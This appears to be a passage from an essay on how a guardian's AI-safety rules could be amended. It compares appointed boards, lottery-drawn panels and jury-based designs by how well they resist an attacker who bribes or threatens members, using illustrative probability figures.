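Suppose an attacker wants to force a harmful amendment through a guardian's amendment body. The attacker has already corrupted 30 percent of the pool. Once the members' names are known, the attacker can approach ten more members a week, and half of them give in to a bribe or a threat. All other members vote honestly and oppose the amendment.

The same attacker might instead want to block the repair of a faulty rule when all the honest members support the repair. The table gives the attacker's chance of success for each aim. The figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many people would sell a vote on a guardian's rules or how fast an attacker could work.

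| Design | Members approached before the vote | Chance of forcing a bad change | Chance of blocking a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed board of nine, long terms, simple majority | all honest members | 83% | 83% |
| Panel of 501, votes on the day of the draw, simple majority | almost none | practically zero | practically zero |
| Panel of 501, sits for six months, simple majority | 260 | 99% | 99% |
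| Two panels of 501, drawn months apart, four weeks each, two thirds needed in both | 40 on each | practically zero | 84% |

The calculation for the board assumes that 30 percent of the people eligible for appointment are corrupt, the same share as in the pool, and that half of the other 70 percent give in when approached. Each member therefore has a 65 percent chance of being corrupt, and the binomial formula gives an 83 percent chance that at least five of the nine members are corrupt. The board also stays in office after the attack, so the attacker can use it again.

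The panel that votes on the day of the draw has about 150 corrupt members, 101 short of a majority. If the same panel sits for 26 weeks and the attacker approaches ten honest members a week, the attacker wins over about 130 of the 260 approached, for a total of 280 corrupt members. They would become a majority after about 20 weeks. If the attacker could approach only five a week, the panel would still have an honest majority after six months.

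An attack on the large panel is more likely to be reported, an advantage that the table leaves out. If one person in a hundred reports an approach to the police, an attacker who approaches 260 members has a 93 percent chance of being reported by at least one of them. For an attacker who approaches the whole board, the chance is at most 9 percent. A six-month panel could therefore survive if a single report were enough to stop the vote and expose the plot. But a patient attacker would use different intermediaries, so that one arrest didn't lead to the others.

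The panel that votes on the same day looks safest by far, but its members would have only a few hours to learn what they were voting on and would depend almost entirely on the briefing. None of the four designs helps against collective threats, such as a threat to kill hostages.

### The price of being hard to change

Two panels resist forced changes well because the attacker needs 334 votes on each and can expect only about 170. But 168 votes on either panel are enough to block a repair. The attacker has about a 60 percent chance of getting that many on any one panel, and so an 84 percent chance of getting them on at least one. By this measure the two-panel design, the most elaborate, is as easy to obstruct as the board of nine.

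Voting on the day of the draw would cut the chance that at least one of the two panels blocks the repair to about 9 percent, but only if every honest member supported it. If one honest person in ten opposed the repair, 37 percent of the pool would vote no, and at least one panel would block it more than 99 percent of the time. A single panel deciding by simple majority would still pass it.

The two-thirds rule causes most of the trouble, not the second panel. If both panels sat for four weeks but decided by simple majority, the attacker would need 251 votes on one of them to block a repair and 251 on both to force a change. With about 170, the attacker would almost never do either. The higher threshold becomes useful when much more of the pool is corrupt. At 45 percent, two panels deciding by simple majority would both pass a bought amendment about 11 percent of the time. Two panels needing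 two thirds would practically never do so, though the attacker could then block every repair.

The US Congress shows that a few people can block a change in the rules even without bribery. After the 2026 elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counted 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and reported that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. A bill still needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep the present rules, and a company that likes them needs only those 35 people on its side.

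A charter could require a larger majority for some changes than for others. Tightening a limit or restoring an earlier version of a rule might need a simple majority, while loosening a limit or altering the amendment procedure might need two thirds. Somebody would have to classify each proposed change, and an attacker would try to have a loosening classified as needing only a simple majority. The distinction also fails for a guardian that is already too strict, because repairing it requires loosening its limits.

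### Experts or politicians draft, a jury decides

A mixed body can give experienced people a role without letting them make the final decision, but seating them with the citizens is a poor way to do it. Brussels uses mixed seating for some policy questions. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) describes one of the region's regular assemblies, on waste management, in which 45 citizens drawn by lot work with 15 members of the regional parliament. Elected politicians then decide whether to adopt the proposals, so bribing the assembly would gain little.

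If a body like that had the final vote on a guardian's rules, the 15 politicians would be easy first targets, because an attacker would know their names for years. If the attacker controlled all of them and 30 percent of the citizens' pool, a majority of 31 out of 60 would require only 16 of the 45 citizens, and the attacker would get at least that many in about 25 percent of draws. If all 60 members came from the lottery, the chance of a corrupt majority would be about 0.04 percent.

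Separating the two groups works better. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* proposes that elected legislators write competing bills and that juries of 500 to 1,000 people choose between them. The first reader to comment on the draft at Equality by Lot asked whether the legislators could keep popular ideas from reaching a jury. The author answered that any single legislator could propose a bill, so one sympathetic legislator would be enough. Two other contributors, Keith Sutherland and Alex Kovner, preferred to require the backing of a larger group, which would leave the jury with fewer options.

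For a guardian, the lower threshold seems better. Suppose 100 elected drafters serve long terms and the attacker controls 65 of them. If a majority must approve every draft, no repair will reach the jury. If one drafter is enough, any of the 35 honest drafters can send a repair to the jury. The attacker's drafters could propose harmful amendments just as easily, but the jury would still have to approve them.

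Letting one drafter propose a text creates a different weakness, though. If a jury chooses between several texts and adopts whichever gets the most votes, a minority can win. Suppose 30 percent of a panel of 501 is corrupt and the honest members want to fix a rule. The attacker has friendly drafters propose three slightly different fixes, along with the harmful text. If the honest members split evenly between the fixes, each fix gets about 117 votes and the harmful text gets 150, even though the same panel would easily have rejected it in a yes-or-no vote. The jury should therefore take a final vote between the leading text and the existing rule, and adopt the new text only if a majority of all members support it. Frazier's Council would face the same problem when it picked three constitutions from a long list.

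The draft also proposes that juries appoint judges and some independent officials from candidates nominated by legislators. Advocates of "election by jury" would extend this to elected offices. A jury could choose a guardian's amendment board this way, but the board's members would then be exposed to bribery and coercion for years, as the Doge was.

Lotteries are also slow in an emergency. The same author doubts that organisers could summon, brief and question a large jury within days, and wants legislators to keep emergency powers. He also fears that a leader could prevent any jury from being drawn, leaving a system that depends on juries unable to act. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that citizens decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. Specialists would diagnose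 technical failures, partly because the details might be dangerous to share widely.

A guardian's charter could combine these ideas by letting a small expert group impose a restriction, such as a halt to one kind of training, that would lapse after 60 days unless a jury confirmed it. An attacker who bought the group could cause a costly pause but could not loosen any limit or make the pause permanent. The jury draw would have to start automatically when the restriction began, because otherwise an attacker could make the restriction lapse by delaying the draw.
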